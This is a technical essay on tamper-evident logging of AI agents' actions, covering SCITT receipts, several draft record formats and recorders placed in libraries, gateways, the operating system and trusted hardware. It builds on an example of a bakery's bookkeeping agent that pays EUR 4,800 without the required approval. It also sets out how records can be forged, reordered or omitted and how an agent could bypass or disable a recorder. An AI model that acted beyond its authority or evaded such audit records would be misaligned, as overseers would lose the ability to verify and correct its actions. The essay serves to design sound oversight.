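The receipt is a second COSE_Sign1 message, this time with the service's signature. The client puts it in the unprotected header of the operator's statement, and the two together make a transparent statement. This is a simplified version for record 41, with the positions and hashes from the log of eight entries:

```
TRANSPARENT STATEMENT (COSE_Sign1)
  protected header
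    1:  ES256                        signature algorithm
    3:  application/json             type of payload
    4:  operator-key-7               key identifier
    15: 1: bookkeeper.example        issuer
        2: payment-2217              subject
        6: 2026-09-14 10:32:08 UTC   time of issue (operator's clock)
  unprotected header
    394: RECEIPT (COSE_Sign1)
           protected header
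             1:   ES256              signature algorithm
             4:   service-key-3      key identifier
             15:  1: log.example     issuer of the receipt
                  2: payment-2217    subject
             395: 1                  type of log
           unprotected header
             396: -1: size 8, index 7, [L6, N45, N03]
           payload:   empty
           signature: the service's
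  payload:   record 41
  signature: the operator's
```

COSE uses numbers in place of field names to save space. Label 394 holds one or more receipts. Label 395 identifies the kind of log, and the value 1 stands for the Merkle tree of RFC 9162 with SHA-256. Label 396 holds the proofs, with -1 for inclusion proofs and -2 for consistency proofs. Verifiers need label 395 to interpret label 396 because the format of the proofs depends on the kind of log. Five of the sample messages in RFC 9943 contain syntax errors that make software reject them, so developers shouldn't copy the samples. In its July slides, the working group calls for a correction.

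The service signs the Merkle root but leaves it out of the receipt, so the receipt's payload is empty. To verify the receipt, the bakery removes it from the transparent statement, hashes the remaining signed statement, and uses the receipt's proof to compute the root from that hash. It then checks the service's signature against that root. Steele and colleagues recommend omitting the root because this forces the verifier to compute it. If the receipt included a root, poorly written software could accept the signature on it without checking that the proof leads to the same root. The bakery can verify the receipt offline if it already has the service's public key.

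SCITT does not require a receipt to include a time. Birkholz and colleagues define the registration time as the moment the service added the statement to its log, but including it is optional. If the bakery wants to prove that record 41 was in the log by the end of September, it needs either a service that adds a time to the receipt's protected header or a separate timestamp token.

A receipt reveals the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of data breaches, where every new receipt shows how many breaches came before. Similarly, if a log held only one firm's payments, anyone with a receipt could see how many the firm had registered.

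The operator can register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts, and a relying party needs to trust only one of those services. Birkholz and colleagues also let the relying party check a single receipt and skip the issuer's signature, which may be enough for routine checks. In a dispute with the operator, the bakery should verify the operator's signature itself, because otherwise it is relying solely on the service to establish that the operator signed record 41.

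### Requirements for the log

SCITT lets a service use a Merkle tree or another structure, as long as it is append-only, rules out equivocation, and is replayable. Replayable means that people with access can check that the service registered each entry correctly.

SCITT requires non-equivocation but does not specify how relying parties can verify it, and it does not require consistency proofs or witnesses. Birkholz and colleagues mention trusted hardware, agreement among several servers and cryptographic evidence as ways to protect the log, and leave the choice to whoever builds the service. A customer told that a service complies with SCITT should therefore ask how it prevents equivocation and who outside the service can check.

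The log doesn't have to be open to everyone. RFC 9943 describes transparency as a publicly available record, but its replayability requirement mentions only authorised readers, and the SCRAPI draft accepts transparency "within a limited community". A restricted log makes sense for payments, but the fewer readers a log has, the easier it is for the service to show them different versions without anyone noticing.

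In practice, services have mostly used trees other than the RFC 9162 tree, the only kind that RFC 9942 defines. According to the IETF (2025) minutes of the working group's November meeting, there was no known deployment of receipts for the RFC 9162 tree. The two deployed implementations came from Microsoft and the company DataTrails. Each has its own tree design, so a verifier needs separate code for each to accept receipts from both. In July 2026 the receipt formats for both designs were still drafts. The signed statement itself is more portable. *scitt* (2025) describes a demonstration in which both companies' services issued receipts for the same signed statement and a third party checked them.

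### When the artifact is an action

Birkholz and colleagues set out three guarantees: relying parties can identify and authenticate the issuer of a statement, they can audit the statement's history, and the issuer can prove that a service logged it. These guarantees are meant to hold even if some issuers, services or auditors are dishonest. Birkholz and colleagues also describe what the standard leaves open, and several of these gaps are more serious for an agent's action than for a software package.

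The standard acknowledges that registration doesn't make a statement true. Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9943 : An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a French commentary on the standard, imagines a publisher who signs a claim that a program works with every version of a library when it really needs version 2 or later. The transparency service won't check the claim against the source code. RFC 9943 compares registration to notarisation, which confused some reviewers. One of them, Mike Bishop, pointed out that notaries have different duties in different countries. Registration is closer to notarisation in the United States, where, as he noted, notaries certify who signed a document without checking its accuracy.

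Other people can expose a false statement about software by obtaining the file, checking that its hash matches the one in the statement, and testing the program. Birkholz and colleagues rely on this kind of scrutiny to hold issuers to account. A payment leaves no such file to test. If record 41 falsely reports an approval, the bakery has to look for evidence in its own messages or the bank's records. SCITT lets other issuers register statements under the same subject, so the bank could log its own account of the payment, but the bank is not obliged to.

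Issuers can also refuse to register a statement, or register only the ones that suit them. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject signed statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. This is good advice for software, because a user can decline to install the package. The bakery can reject record 41 too, but the money has already gone, and an operator with something to hide may prefer to have no record at all. The advice would work better if the bank refused to pay until it saw a receipt for the agent's instruction. Every payment would then depend on the transparency service being available. SCRAPI makes little provision for this, and describes such services as unlikely to be in the critical path of safety-critical operations. SCITT also doesn't require logs to support proofs that an entry is absent, so the bakery may have to read the whole log to show that the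 operator never registered the payment.

The order of the log can mislead as well. Unless the registration policy promises otherwise, relying parties can't assume that a service logged statements in the order the issuers made them. It rarely matters whether a malware scan comes before or after a list of components, but the bakery's dispute is about whether the approval came before the payment. Suppose the owner approves the payment at 11:00, half an hour too late. If the operator registers the approval before the payment, the log seems to show that the agent had permission.

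Times in the protected header can help. SCRAPI requires them for statements whose truth depends on when somebody made them, such as "it is raining", which may be true when first submitted and false when resubmitted. The operator can supply the time from its own clock, but if the time has to come from a third party, the draft recommends a timestamp token or something similar. A token on the 11:00 approval proves only that the approval existed by 11:00, so the operator could still claim that the owner approved the payment earlier and the approval was registered late. Including the hash of the signed approval in the payment record is better, since nobody can include the hash of an approval that doesn't exist yet. If the payment record also has an outside timestamp from about 10:32, the operator can't have written it after the owner's late approval.

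According to SCRAPI, submitting the same statement twice poses little danger, because a second copy of a claim about a file usually does no harm. Two identical payment records, however, could mean either that the operator logged one payment twice or that the agent paid the supplier twice. Each action therefore needs its own identifier inside the signed part of the record.

Finding the right keys is a problem for both files and actions. SCRAPI has services publish their keys at a fixed web address, but SCITT has no equivalent for issuers. The bakery must get the operator's key from a certificate or from the contract. SCITT also doesn't specify how to revoke a compromised key or withdraw a receipt. An operator that finds a mistake in record 41 can register a correction, but the original transparent statement will still verify. An insurer that received the original in September and never consults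 the log again won't learn about the correction.

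## What goes into a record of an agent's action

SCITT leaves the payload to the issuer, so somebody has to decide which of an agent's actions need a statement and what each statement should contain. In 2026 several people proposed answers in Internet-Drafts, which are working papers that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless revised. The IETF has adopted none of the drafts discussed here, and most come from small companies that sell related products.

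*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) covers the whole process, from choosing which actions to record through verifying the finished records. The draft expired on 15 October 2026, apparently without a newer revision, but later drafts still refer to it. It is specific enough to test on the bakery's payment.

### Which actions need a record

Emirdag requires exactly one record for every "material action", meaning an action that does at least one of the following:

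- starts, authorises or confirms a transfer of money or financial instruments
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
- reads, changes or sends data that regulations protect
- produces a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- makes a change in an outside system that is not trivial to undo

The payment to the flour supplier clearly qualifies. Reading invoice 2217 may qualify if the invoice contains personal data, but looking up the price of flour on a public website does not. Emirdag also advises operators to treat any action with externally observable consequences as material, which is much broader than the five criteria. Listing the files on another company's server moves no money and changes nothing, so the five criteria may not cover it, but a company investigating a break-in would want a record of it.

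The draft has one action type for initiating a payment and another for executing it, but doesn't specify whether a single payment needs one record or two.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) avoid most of this judgement. Both assume a control point between the agent and its tools, and call for a record of each action that reaches it, regardless of the action's consequences. That rule is easier to apply, but it misses any action that bypasses the control point.

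### The fields of a payment record

Emirdag's record has 34 fields, many of them optional. This is a shortened version for record 41, with *c*₄₁ for the hash of its payload and *h*₄₀ and *h*₄₁ for the chain hashes:

```
PROTECTED HEADER
  alg                    ES256
  kid                    operator-key-7
  issuer                 bookkeeper.example
  subject                bakery-bookkeeper
  content_hash           c41
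  prev_chain_hash        h40
  chain_hash             h41
  sequence_number        41
  action_timestamp_ms    1789381927000
  agent_id               bakery-bookkeeper

PAYLOAD (selected fields)
  action_type            payment_initiation
  captured_timestamp_ms  1789381927040
  agent_version          model and software versions
  principal_id           the bakery
  input_hash             hash of the agent's input
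  tool_calls             one call to the bank, with hashes
                         of what went in and came out
  outcome_state          completed
  outcome_hash           hash of the agent's output
  outcome_summary        EUR 4,800 to Molen Flour, invoice 2217
  external_refs          the bank's payment reference
  consumer_instructions  owner approves payments above EUR 1,000
  intent_attestation     null
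```

A record has a header and a payload, and the operator signs both. The record's subject is the agent, not the individual payment. The header repeats the agent's name and the time so that a verifier can check the chain without seeing the payload.

The record has no dedicated field for the amount, the payee or the approval. The amount and payee appear only in an optional summary or in data the record stores only as a hash. The closest thing to an approval field is `intent_attestation`, an optional reference to a signed statement of what the customer wanted. A null there could mean that nobody approved the payment, or only that the operator never uses the field. The bakery should therefore require the field in its contract, with an explicit value for "no approval".

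Another payload field, the time at which the transparency service admitted the record, can't work as described. It is null until admission, but the operator hashes and signs the payload before then, so filling it in would invalidate both the hash and the signature. The receipt has its own admission time, which relying parties should use instead.

### Chaining two payments

Emirdag links the records with this formula:

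chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ prev_chain_hash ‖ action_timestamp_ms ‖ agent_id)

Two programs will compute the same result only if they join exactly the same bytes, so the draft fixes the layout:

| Input | Length in bytes | Value for record 41 |
|---|---|---|
| content_hash | 32 | *c*₄₁ |
| prev_chain_hash | 32 | *h*₄₀ |
| action_timestamp_ms, highest byte first | 8 | 00 00 01 A0 9F 79 60 58 |
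| length of agent_id | 4 | 00 00 00 11 |
| agent_id in UTF-8 | 17 | bakery-bookkeeper |

The first four inputs always take 76 bytes, and the agent's name adds 17, for a total of 93. The first record in a chain has number 0 and uses 32 zero bytes as its previous hash.

Suppose that at 10:40 the agent pays an electricity bill of 310 euros, and the operator writes record 42. Its previous hash is *h*₄₁, and its own chain hash *h*₄₂ comes from *c*₄₂, *h*₄₁, the new time and the same name. The bakery later receives both records and applies Emirdag's four verification steps to each:

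1. Hash the payload and compare the result with `content_hash` in the header. For record 42 this should give *c*₄₂.
2. Put the four header values into the formula and compare the result with `chain_hash`. For record 42 this should give *h*₄₂.
3. Check the operator's signature with its public key.
4. Check that the sequence number is one higher than in the record before. Here 42 follows 41.

If somebody changes only the payload of record 41, step 1 fails. If they also correct both hashes but lack the operator's key, step 3 fails.

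Now suppose the operator itself replaces record 41 in November with a version that includes an approval. It computes a new content hash and a new chain hash, *h*′₄₁, and signs the result, but leaves record 42 unchanged. The new record 41 passes all four steps. So does the old record 42, because step 2 uses the previous hash in record 42's own header and step 4 checks only the numbers. The bakery can detect the forgery only by comparing the previous hash in record 42, which is still *h*₄₁, with the chain hash in the new record 41, and none of the four steps includes that comparison. The omission is probably an oversight, since Emirdag lists the preceding chain hash among the inputs to verification and requires the transparency service to check the link before admitting a record. Implementers should add the comparison as a fifth step.

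Even with five steps, an operator that also rebuilds record 42 will pass. The bakery then needs a receipt in which the service has signed *h*₄₁ together with the number 41. The number matters because the formula doesn't use it, so an operator could renumber a record and sign it again without changing its chain hash.

The service must also reject any record whose capture time is more than 300 seconds from its submission. This limits late entries, but if the service is unreachable for ten minutes, the operator is left with records that the service has to refuse. The operator can then leave them out or sign them again with false capture times. The rule also doesn't limit how long before capture the action took place, so an operator can still register a record today for an action it dates to last month.

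### A hash chain instead of a Merkle tree

Emirdag writes that the chain hash in a receipt gives the same structural guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. This is right for earlier records. Since *h*₄₁ depends on every record from 0 to 41, a service that has signed it can't alter any of them without contradicting its signature, just as if it had signed a Merkle root over those 42 records.

Proving that a record belongs to a hash chain requires data from every later record. Suppose the chain has 60 records and the bakery's insurer holds *h*₆₀, the chain's hash at record 60. To show that record 41 belongs to the insurer's chain, the bakery must provide the content hash and time of each of the 19 later records. These total 760 bytes, compared with at most 192 for a Merkle proof, and they reveal when the agent took each of those 19 actions. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization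 Records* (Munoz, 2026) also uses a hash chain. It notes that its proofs grow with the distance to a signed checkpoint, and suggests frequent checkpoints to keep them short.

Because Emirdag gives every agent its own chain and nothing connects them, a service could also delete the bookkeeping agent's whole chain and all the others would still verify. Deleting the same entries from one shared Merkle tree would change the root. With separate chains, only someone who held a receipt from the missing chain could challenge the deletion. Munoz's software reduces this risk by signing checkpoints computed from the latest hash of every chain.

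Neither structure prevents equivocation by itself. Emirdag relies on SCITT to guarantee that no two relying parties see different versions of a chain, but SCITT requires services to ensure this without providing a way to check that they do. Toraman similarly claimed in the first revision that registration provides non-equivocation, but withdrew the claim in the August revision, explaining that an offline holder of a receipt would also need consistency proofs and monitoring of the log.

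The chain also forces each agent to log its actions one at a time, because the operator can't finish record 42 before it has *h*₄₁. Emirdag allows two arrangements. The operator can run a queue for each agent, or the service can number the records and return each chain hash for use in the next. If a round trip to the service takes 50 milliseconds, the second arrangement allows at most 20 records a second for each agent. Different agents don't delay each other, but Emirdag's `agent_id` identifies a deployment, so a hundred parallel copies of the bookkeeping agent would share one queue. Their records would be chained in the order they reached the queue, which may differ from the order of the actions. With a Merkle log, the service can accept statements from all the copies at once and add them in batches.

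### Permission, attempt and result

Emirdag's record describes a payment after the event, but the bakery's complaint is about what happened before it, which Munoz's draft covers. Before an agent's request goes out, the party that controls permission signs a Permit, which records the policy it applied, its decision (allow, deny or challenge), who asked, and a hash of the exact request. After sending an allowed request, that party signs a Closure Record with a hash of the request as sent and hashes of the response. A verifier compares the two request hashes. If the agent got permission to pay 480 euros and then sent a request for 4,800, the hashes should differ.

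In Munoz's own software, the two hashes always match because it copies the hash from the Permit into the Closure Record instead of hashing what it sent. The software compares the requests when sending and blocks a mismatch, but it produces no second signed record of that check. As Munoz acknowledges, someone who holds only the two signed records can't confirm that the authorised request was the one sent. The software also doesn't produce COSE signatures yet, so its Permits aren't SCITT statements.

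Before hashing a request, the software removes timestamps, request identifiers and idempotency keys (which let a server tell a retry from a new request). An investigator can then match several attempts at the same request. But if the agent pays the same invoice twice, both requests can have the same hash, and the investigator can tell them apart only by their separate Permits.

Agents can also pass work to other agents, so Munoz lets one Permit descend from another. The verifier must check that the child Permit grants no more authority than its parent. If the bakery's agent may pay up to 1,000 euros, a helper agent it starts should not have a limit of 5,000. The published comparison rules cover only some of the limits that Munoz's software enforces, so an outsider can repeat only part of the check.

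The bakery needs a permission record to show that the agent had permission and a linked outcome record to show whether the payment went through, because neither record can show both. Munoz recommends putting the Permit's identifier in the `parent_record_id` field of Emirdag's record. But Emirdag reserves that field for the identifier of another agent record, so software that follows Emirdag's definition would look for an agent record instead of a Permit.

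Mih looks more closely at the result. The record, called an Agent Action Capsule, gives the effect of an action one of five states:

- planned: the agent intends the payment but has not sent it
- dispatched: the instruction has gone to the bank, and nobody has seen the result
- confirmed: somebody has seen the result, and the Capsule includes a hash of the bank's response
- failed: the runtime reported a failure
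- reverted: a later step undid the payment

A verifier must reject a "confirmed" Capsule that has no response hash. Mih's conclusion that a producer "cannot present an attempt as a completion" is too strong, because a producer can insert the hash of an invented response. The bakery can check the hash only after it obtains the bank's actual reply, and that reply may mean only that the bank has accepted the instruction for processing. Still, the rule prevents careless overstatement and commits a dishonest operator to one version of the response.

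Once the instruction has gone out, the Capsule must also identify who vouches for the effect. If the payment is only planned, or a rule blocked it, there is no effect and the Capsule must leave this out. The highest grade applies when the control point carried out the action and observed the result directly. The grade is lower if the control point only approved the action and the agent's runtime reported success. Both grades describe the producer's own side, and neither requires the bank to confirm anything.

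Toraman combines some of these states. One of the seven possible verdicts in an action receipt, EXECUTED, means that the control point dispatched or attempted the action. Toraman states that the receipt does not establish that the agent was right, that its inputs were true or complete, that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the receiving system succeeded, or that anything happened in the physical world. Verifiers must treat prior approval, the reported result and the physical effect as separate claims, since any one of them can be false while the others are true.

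Toraman's receipt has fields for an approver's name and the time of approval, but the name is an unverified label. At the bakery, a receipt with "owner, 10:31" in those fields would pass every check even if the owner had never approved the action. To prove the approval, the owner would have to sign it separately.

### Actions that were blocked or refused

If the agent had followed the contract, the control point would have stopped the payment at 10:32 and asked the owner. This would be hard to record in Emirdag's format, which lists the possible outcomes as completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and awaiting confirmation, but has no outcome for an action that a rule stopped beforehand.

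Mih requires a Capsule for every decision, including blocks, denials, errors and timeouts, and argues that a log of only completed actions can't show whether the safeguards ever worked. In the bakery's case, the operator would write one Capsule at 10:32, recording that the payment was planned and the decision was passed to a human. If the owner approved at 11:00, a second Capsule would record the payment and point back to the first, which would stay unchanged. A separate yes-or-no field records whether a human made the decision, and Mih forbids a producer from setting it to "yes" when only an automatic policy made it. Of all the fields in these drafts, this one comes closest to answering the bakery's question, although the operator still fills it in.

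*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies a similar idea to systems that generate text or images. Its motivating case is an incident in January 2026 when, by Kamimura's account, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check whether Grok was refusing any requests.

The system first records an ATTEMPT, before any safety check begins. It then records exactly one outcome for that attempt: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a completed request or ERROR for a technical failure. In a complete set of records,

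attempts = denials + generations + errors.

If a day's records contain 1,000 attempts, 50 denials, 940 generations and 8 errors, two requests have no recorded outcome. The totals can match by accident when one request has two outcomes and another has none, so verifiers must also match each outcome to its attempt by identifier. The system records each attempt before the safety check, so it can't wait and log only the requests with favorable results. But the totals still balance if the system never records an attempt, or if somebody removes an attempt together with its outcome.

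Kamimura leaves refused agent actions to another individual draft, Sabey's *Refusal Transparency* (2026), which defines signed digests of actions that a governing system refused to allow. The two-step method would also suit the bakery's agent, which could register one statement when it decides to pay and another when it has the result. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

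The drafts compare as follows in December 2026:

| Draft | What it records | When | Who signs | Revision and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | A material action and its outcome | After the action | The operator | 00, expired 15 October 2026 |
| Munoz | Permission for a request, then its outcome | Before sending and again afterwards | The party that grants permission, which may also run the log | 01, expires 19 January 2027 |
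| Mih | A decision and what is known of its effect | At every decision, including blocks | Any number of keys, and separately whoever registers it | 06, expires 28 May 2027 |
| Toraman | An action at the control point, with a verdict | When the control point handles the action | The control point | 01, expires 16 February 2027 |
| Kamimura | A request for content and its outcome | Before the safety check and after the outcome | The AI system | 04, expires 27 April 2027 |

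These formats are still changing quickly. In June, Mih placed the whole Capsule inside a SCITT signed statement. In the November revision, the producer signs only the Capsule's hash, and a separate signed statement registers that hash. This lets several parties sign the same Capsule without changing it. Under the November revision, only the fourth version of the format is valid, so Capsules in the June format no longer verify. Mih has also filed intellectual-property disclosures on the draft, which developers should read before building on it.

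### Hashes, sessions and reasoning

All five authors prefer hashes to raw content. Kamimura forbids storing the prompt, and Toraman forbids producers from putting prompts, tool arguments or secrets anywhere in a receipt. This keeps confidential material out of the log, although short values such as amounts are easy to guess from a plain hash. Somebody must also keep an exact copy of the original, because the hash proves nothing without it. Readable summaries help, but Emirdag's verification steps don't compare them with the hashed data, so a summary of "EUR 480" would pass even if the hashed payment was for EUR 4,800.

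Toraman lets each producer choose how to hash an action's parameters, so two producers can get different hashes from identical payment details. The bakery therefore can't simply compare the bank's hash of the payment with the operator's.

The five drafts also record single actions or requests rather than whole sessions. A single record can go to the log immediately, and the bakery can show record 41 to its insurer without revealing the rest of the day. But some misconduct is visible only across several records. If the agent had paid the flour supplier five times at 960 euros, each payment would have been under the limit and each record would have looked normal. Emirdag therefore includes session and workflow identifiers that let an auditor collect related records. Other proposals record whole sessions. Mih contrasts the Capsule with one such record, an audit record written when a session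 closes, and Birkholz and co-authors have drafted a format for complete agent conversations. A record written only at the end can be lost if the agent crashes first.

The drafts give little space to the model's written reasoning. Emirdag and Mih allow a hash of it but keep the text out of the record, and Toraman's fixed list of fields doesn't include it. Reasoning can contain private data and isn't needed to prove that a payment took place, but it can matter a great deal for understanding why an agent acted. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators who could read the models' reasoning disagreed with the company about the agents' goal. Registering a hash of the reasoning at the time would have committed the operator to one version of the text, but investigators would still have needed OpenAI to keep the text and hand it over.

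## Where the recorder sits and who holds the signing key

The drafts specify what a record should contain, but they largely take for granted the recorder, the program that writes it. The recorder can record only the actions that reach it, and anyone who controls it or its signing key can produce false records. Developers can put the recorder inside the agent's program, at a gateway that tool calls pass through, in the operating system, or in memory that the processor shields from the machine's owner.

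### Inside the agent's program

Asqav is an open-source Python library that runs inside the harness. A developer adds a one-line marker above a function, such as one that sends payments. Each time the agent calls that function, the library signs a record of the call and links it to the previous record in a hash chain. According to Help Net Security's *Asqav*, the library supports five agent frameworks, attaches a timestamp token to each signature and uses a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It can also block actions that match a pattern, such as deleting data, or hold a critical action until a minimum number of people approve it.

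A recorder in this position can capture the prompt, the model's proposed action and the tool's reply, all in readable form. It misses separate programs that the agent starts and functions that the developer forgot to mark. João André Gomes Marques, who wrote Asqav, told Help Net Security that the chain breaks if someone tries to omit an entry. As with *halo-record*, that is true only if nobody rebuilds the chain. An action that never reached the library also leaves no gap in the chain.

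The library also has little protection from the program it runs in. An agent that can run code or edit files there may be able to switch the library off or make it sign a false record, and so can the operator. When Asqav can't reach the project's online service, it signs records locally and queues them until the connection returns. Nobody outside has a copy until then, so someone with access to the machine could discard the queue. The library's main attraction is convenience. It installs with one command, and Marques emphasises easy adoption but gives no timings.

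### At a gateway

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such requests, so one gateway can cover many tools. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a gateway that inspects every request and response and records the agent, tool, parameters and outcome in its audit entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that intercepts tool calls in this way. For record 41, it would store the payment the model proposed, the rule that applied and its verdict, any human approval, the request actually sent to the bank, and the bank's reply. These fields suit the bakery's dispute better than those in most of the draft formats. The paper also recommends that the approver sign the specific action.

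The prototype's protections were added one layer at a time, and each version was measured on an Apple M-series computer with 16 GB of memory. The timings come from 30 runs, each with 10,000 synthetic tool calls. The tampering tests attacked one log of the same length at ten positions.

| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event | Tampering detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
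| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 | None |
| Structured record | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 | None |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 | Reordering, and 9 of 10 edits and deletions |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | All edits, deletions and reordering |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | All of these, and forked logs |

The full system takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the totals as the amount the system adds, but either amount is negligible next to a call to a bank. Events are slow when the recorder closes a batch of 100, builds the tree and signs a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. On 38 real events from a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

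The detection results need more caution. The hash chain caught every edit except the one to the last record, so the simulated attacker did not rebuild the chain after making edits. An operator could rebuild it, and only the anchored version addresses that case.

Anchoring means publishing a hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. After each batch, the recorder computes

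*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of the new batch and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the value it published for the previous one. Only this hash and a pointer to its predecessor go on the blockchain. If the operator later drops a whole batch, the next pointer no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 anchors on a test network, measured the computation each used, and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. With one anchor per 100 events, 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Anchoring every ten events would cost ten times as much.

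The operator can still rewrite any records made since the last anchor. At the paper's assumed rate of one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds. But if the bakery's agent makes 20 payments a day, it takes five days to fill a batch. An agent that acts this rarely should therefore anchor at fixed time intervals. At the paper's prices, anchoring every hour would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network.

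Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that with anchoring, the parties don't need to agree in advance on a neutral body to hold the evidence. But the bakery must know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the operator's recorder. Otherwise the operator could anchor a different history from each of two accounts and decide in November which account to acknowledge. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties already have an auditor they both accept.

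A gateway can't record actions that bypass it. If the agent can open its own network connection and knows the bank password, it can pay the flour supplier directly. The operator can prevent this by giving the password only to the gateway. The gateway also can't record what the tool does after receiving the request. Since the MCP release of July 2026, any request can go to any copy of a server. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) points out that no single component then has the whole interaction, so an auditor may have to combine records from several gateways.

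### In the operating system

The operating system handles every file and network connection on the machine, so a recorder there can catch actions that bypass both the library and the gateway. Two common Linux tools for this are auditd, which logs system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system), and eBPF, which lets administrators attach small monitoring programs to the same events. Zhang notes that both can record that a process opened a file or started a program, but not which of the agent's actions the event belonged to. For record 41, they might show that the bookkeeping program sent encrypted data to the bank's address at 10:32, but not the amount or any sign of approval. An administrator can also edit auditd's plain-text log.

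Zhang presents PunkGo as auditing at this level and calls it a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program and doesn't capture system calls. The agent carries out a command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that these fields have the right format, but not that the hashes correspond to real data, and adds them to its Merkle log. It can also pause a matching action until a person approves it, and it logs both the request and the answer. But because the agent carries out actions itself, it can make a payment, for example, without submitting anything to PunkGo.

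PunkGo therefore guarantees a complete record only of actions that the agent submits, that its permissions allow and that fit its budget. PunkGo doesn't log submissions that exceed the permissions, so its log wouldn't show a bakery whether its agent kept trying forbidden payments. Zhang defends this by arguing that every attempt uses up part of the agent's budget, which limits repeated probing. In the design as described, however, the permission check comes first, and a rejected request never reaches the step that deducts from the budget.

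On a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-14700K processor and a solid-state disk, PunkGo took a median of 0.67 milliseconds to record a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, over 200 timed runs. It handled between 390 and 450 actions a second in five-second tests. PunkGo slows down as the log grows, because it loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry, and these tests all began with an empty log. The slowdown may already affect the five-second tests, which added about 2,000 entries. Actions other than reads took an average of about 2.5 milliseconds in those tests, twice the median from the timed runs. Generating one inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would reach 100,000 entries in just over three months. Zhang thinks this can be fixed, because a proof needs only a few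 of the hashes.

Monitoring real system calls could complement a recorder like PunkGo, because a recorded payment with no matching network connection, or a connection with no matching record, would be suspicious. Zhang suggests this as future work, but matching low-level events to an agent's actions is still a research problem.

### In hardware-protected memory

In all three places, the machine's administrator can alter the recorder. Some recent processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware encrypts the program's memory and keeps the administrator and the operating system out. The processor can also sign a statement about which software is running there, a process called remote attestation.

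TRACE is a specification for hardware-backed agent records. The Linux Foundation took over its governance from OPAQUE on 25 August 2026 and lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers (Linux Foundation, 2026). In its announcement, the foundation assigned the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine later noted that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the group from their statements. TRACE's software had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though automated build systems can inflate such counts.

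TRACE's reference gateway, which AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents, works as follows:

1. The gateway starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures the software that it loads, which means taking a hash of it.
2. The gateway hashes its installed code, its rules and its configuration, and passes the result to the processor.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the hardware measurement and the gateway's hash. The chip maker's published keys let outsiders check this signature.
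4. The gateway checks each tool call against the rules and adds the call and its decision to a hash chain.
5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record with a separate key that never leaves the TEE.

So the processor signs a description of the gateway, not the payment itself. It also signs the hash from step 2 without checking how the gateway computed it. A modified gateway could submit the hash of the approved version, and only the hardware measurement from step 1 would reveal the change. A relying party therefore has to compare both the measurement and the hash with the values it expects.

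AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* gives a sample record. This is a shortened version, adapted to a session in which the bakery's agent made three tool calls:

```
subject           bakery-bookkeeper
model             provider, name, hash of the weights
runtime           AMD SEV-SNP, hardware measurement
policy            hash of the rules, mode "enforce"
tool_transcript   hash of the calls, count 3
appraisal         "affirming", address of the verifier
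transparency      link to a log entry
cnf               the gateway's public key
```

The record is an Entity Attestation Token, a format for claims about a device and its software that the IETF standardised in RFC 9711. TRACE adds the fields about agents. RFC 9334 defines the roles in handling the claims. The attester, here the machine with the gateway, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with the chip maker's keys and the expected measurements, and issues a result. The relying party, here the bakery's accountant, decides whether that result is good enough. An early draft of the token standard, IETF's *EAT* (2021), lets a token hold either evidence or a result. A TRACE record holds evidence in its `runtime` field and a result in its `appraisal` field. In AgenTrust's sample, the result is the word "affirming" and the verifier's address, without the verifier's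 signature, so the accountant should ask the verifier for a signed result or repeat the check.

The hardware attestation report shows which program wrote the record, but it takes an outside log, such as a SCITT log, to reveal that the operator later deleted or replaced it. TRACE has a field for a link to a log entry, but the accountant has to fetch the proof separately, whereas a receipt would include it. In July 2026, Siddique, who leads OPAQUE's platform work, wrote that logging each record was still in progress. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole agent sessions that would work both in a SCITT log and as RFC 9334 evidence.

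Some fields may be backed only by the gateway's own assertion. The sample includes a hash of a Claude model's weights, but Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and doesn't publish the weights, so a gateway that only relays tool calls can't compute the hash. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes claims about the integrity of the model itself, but the model would have to run on hardware that can attest to it.

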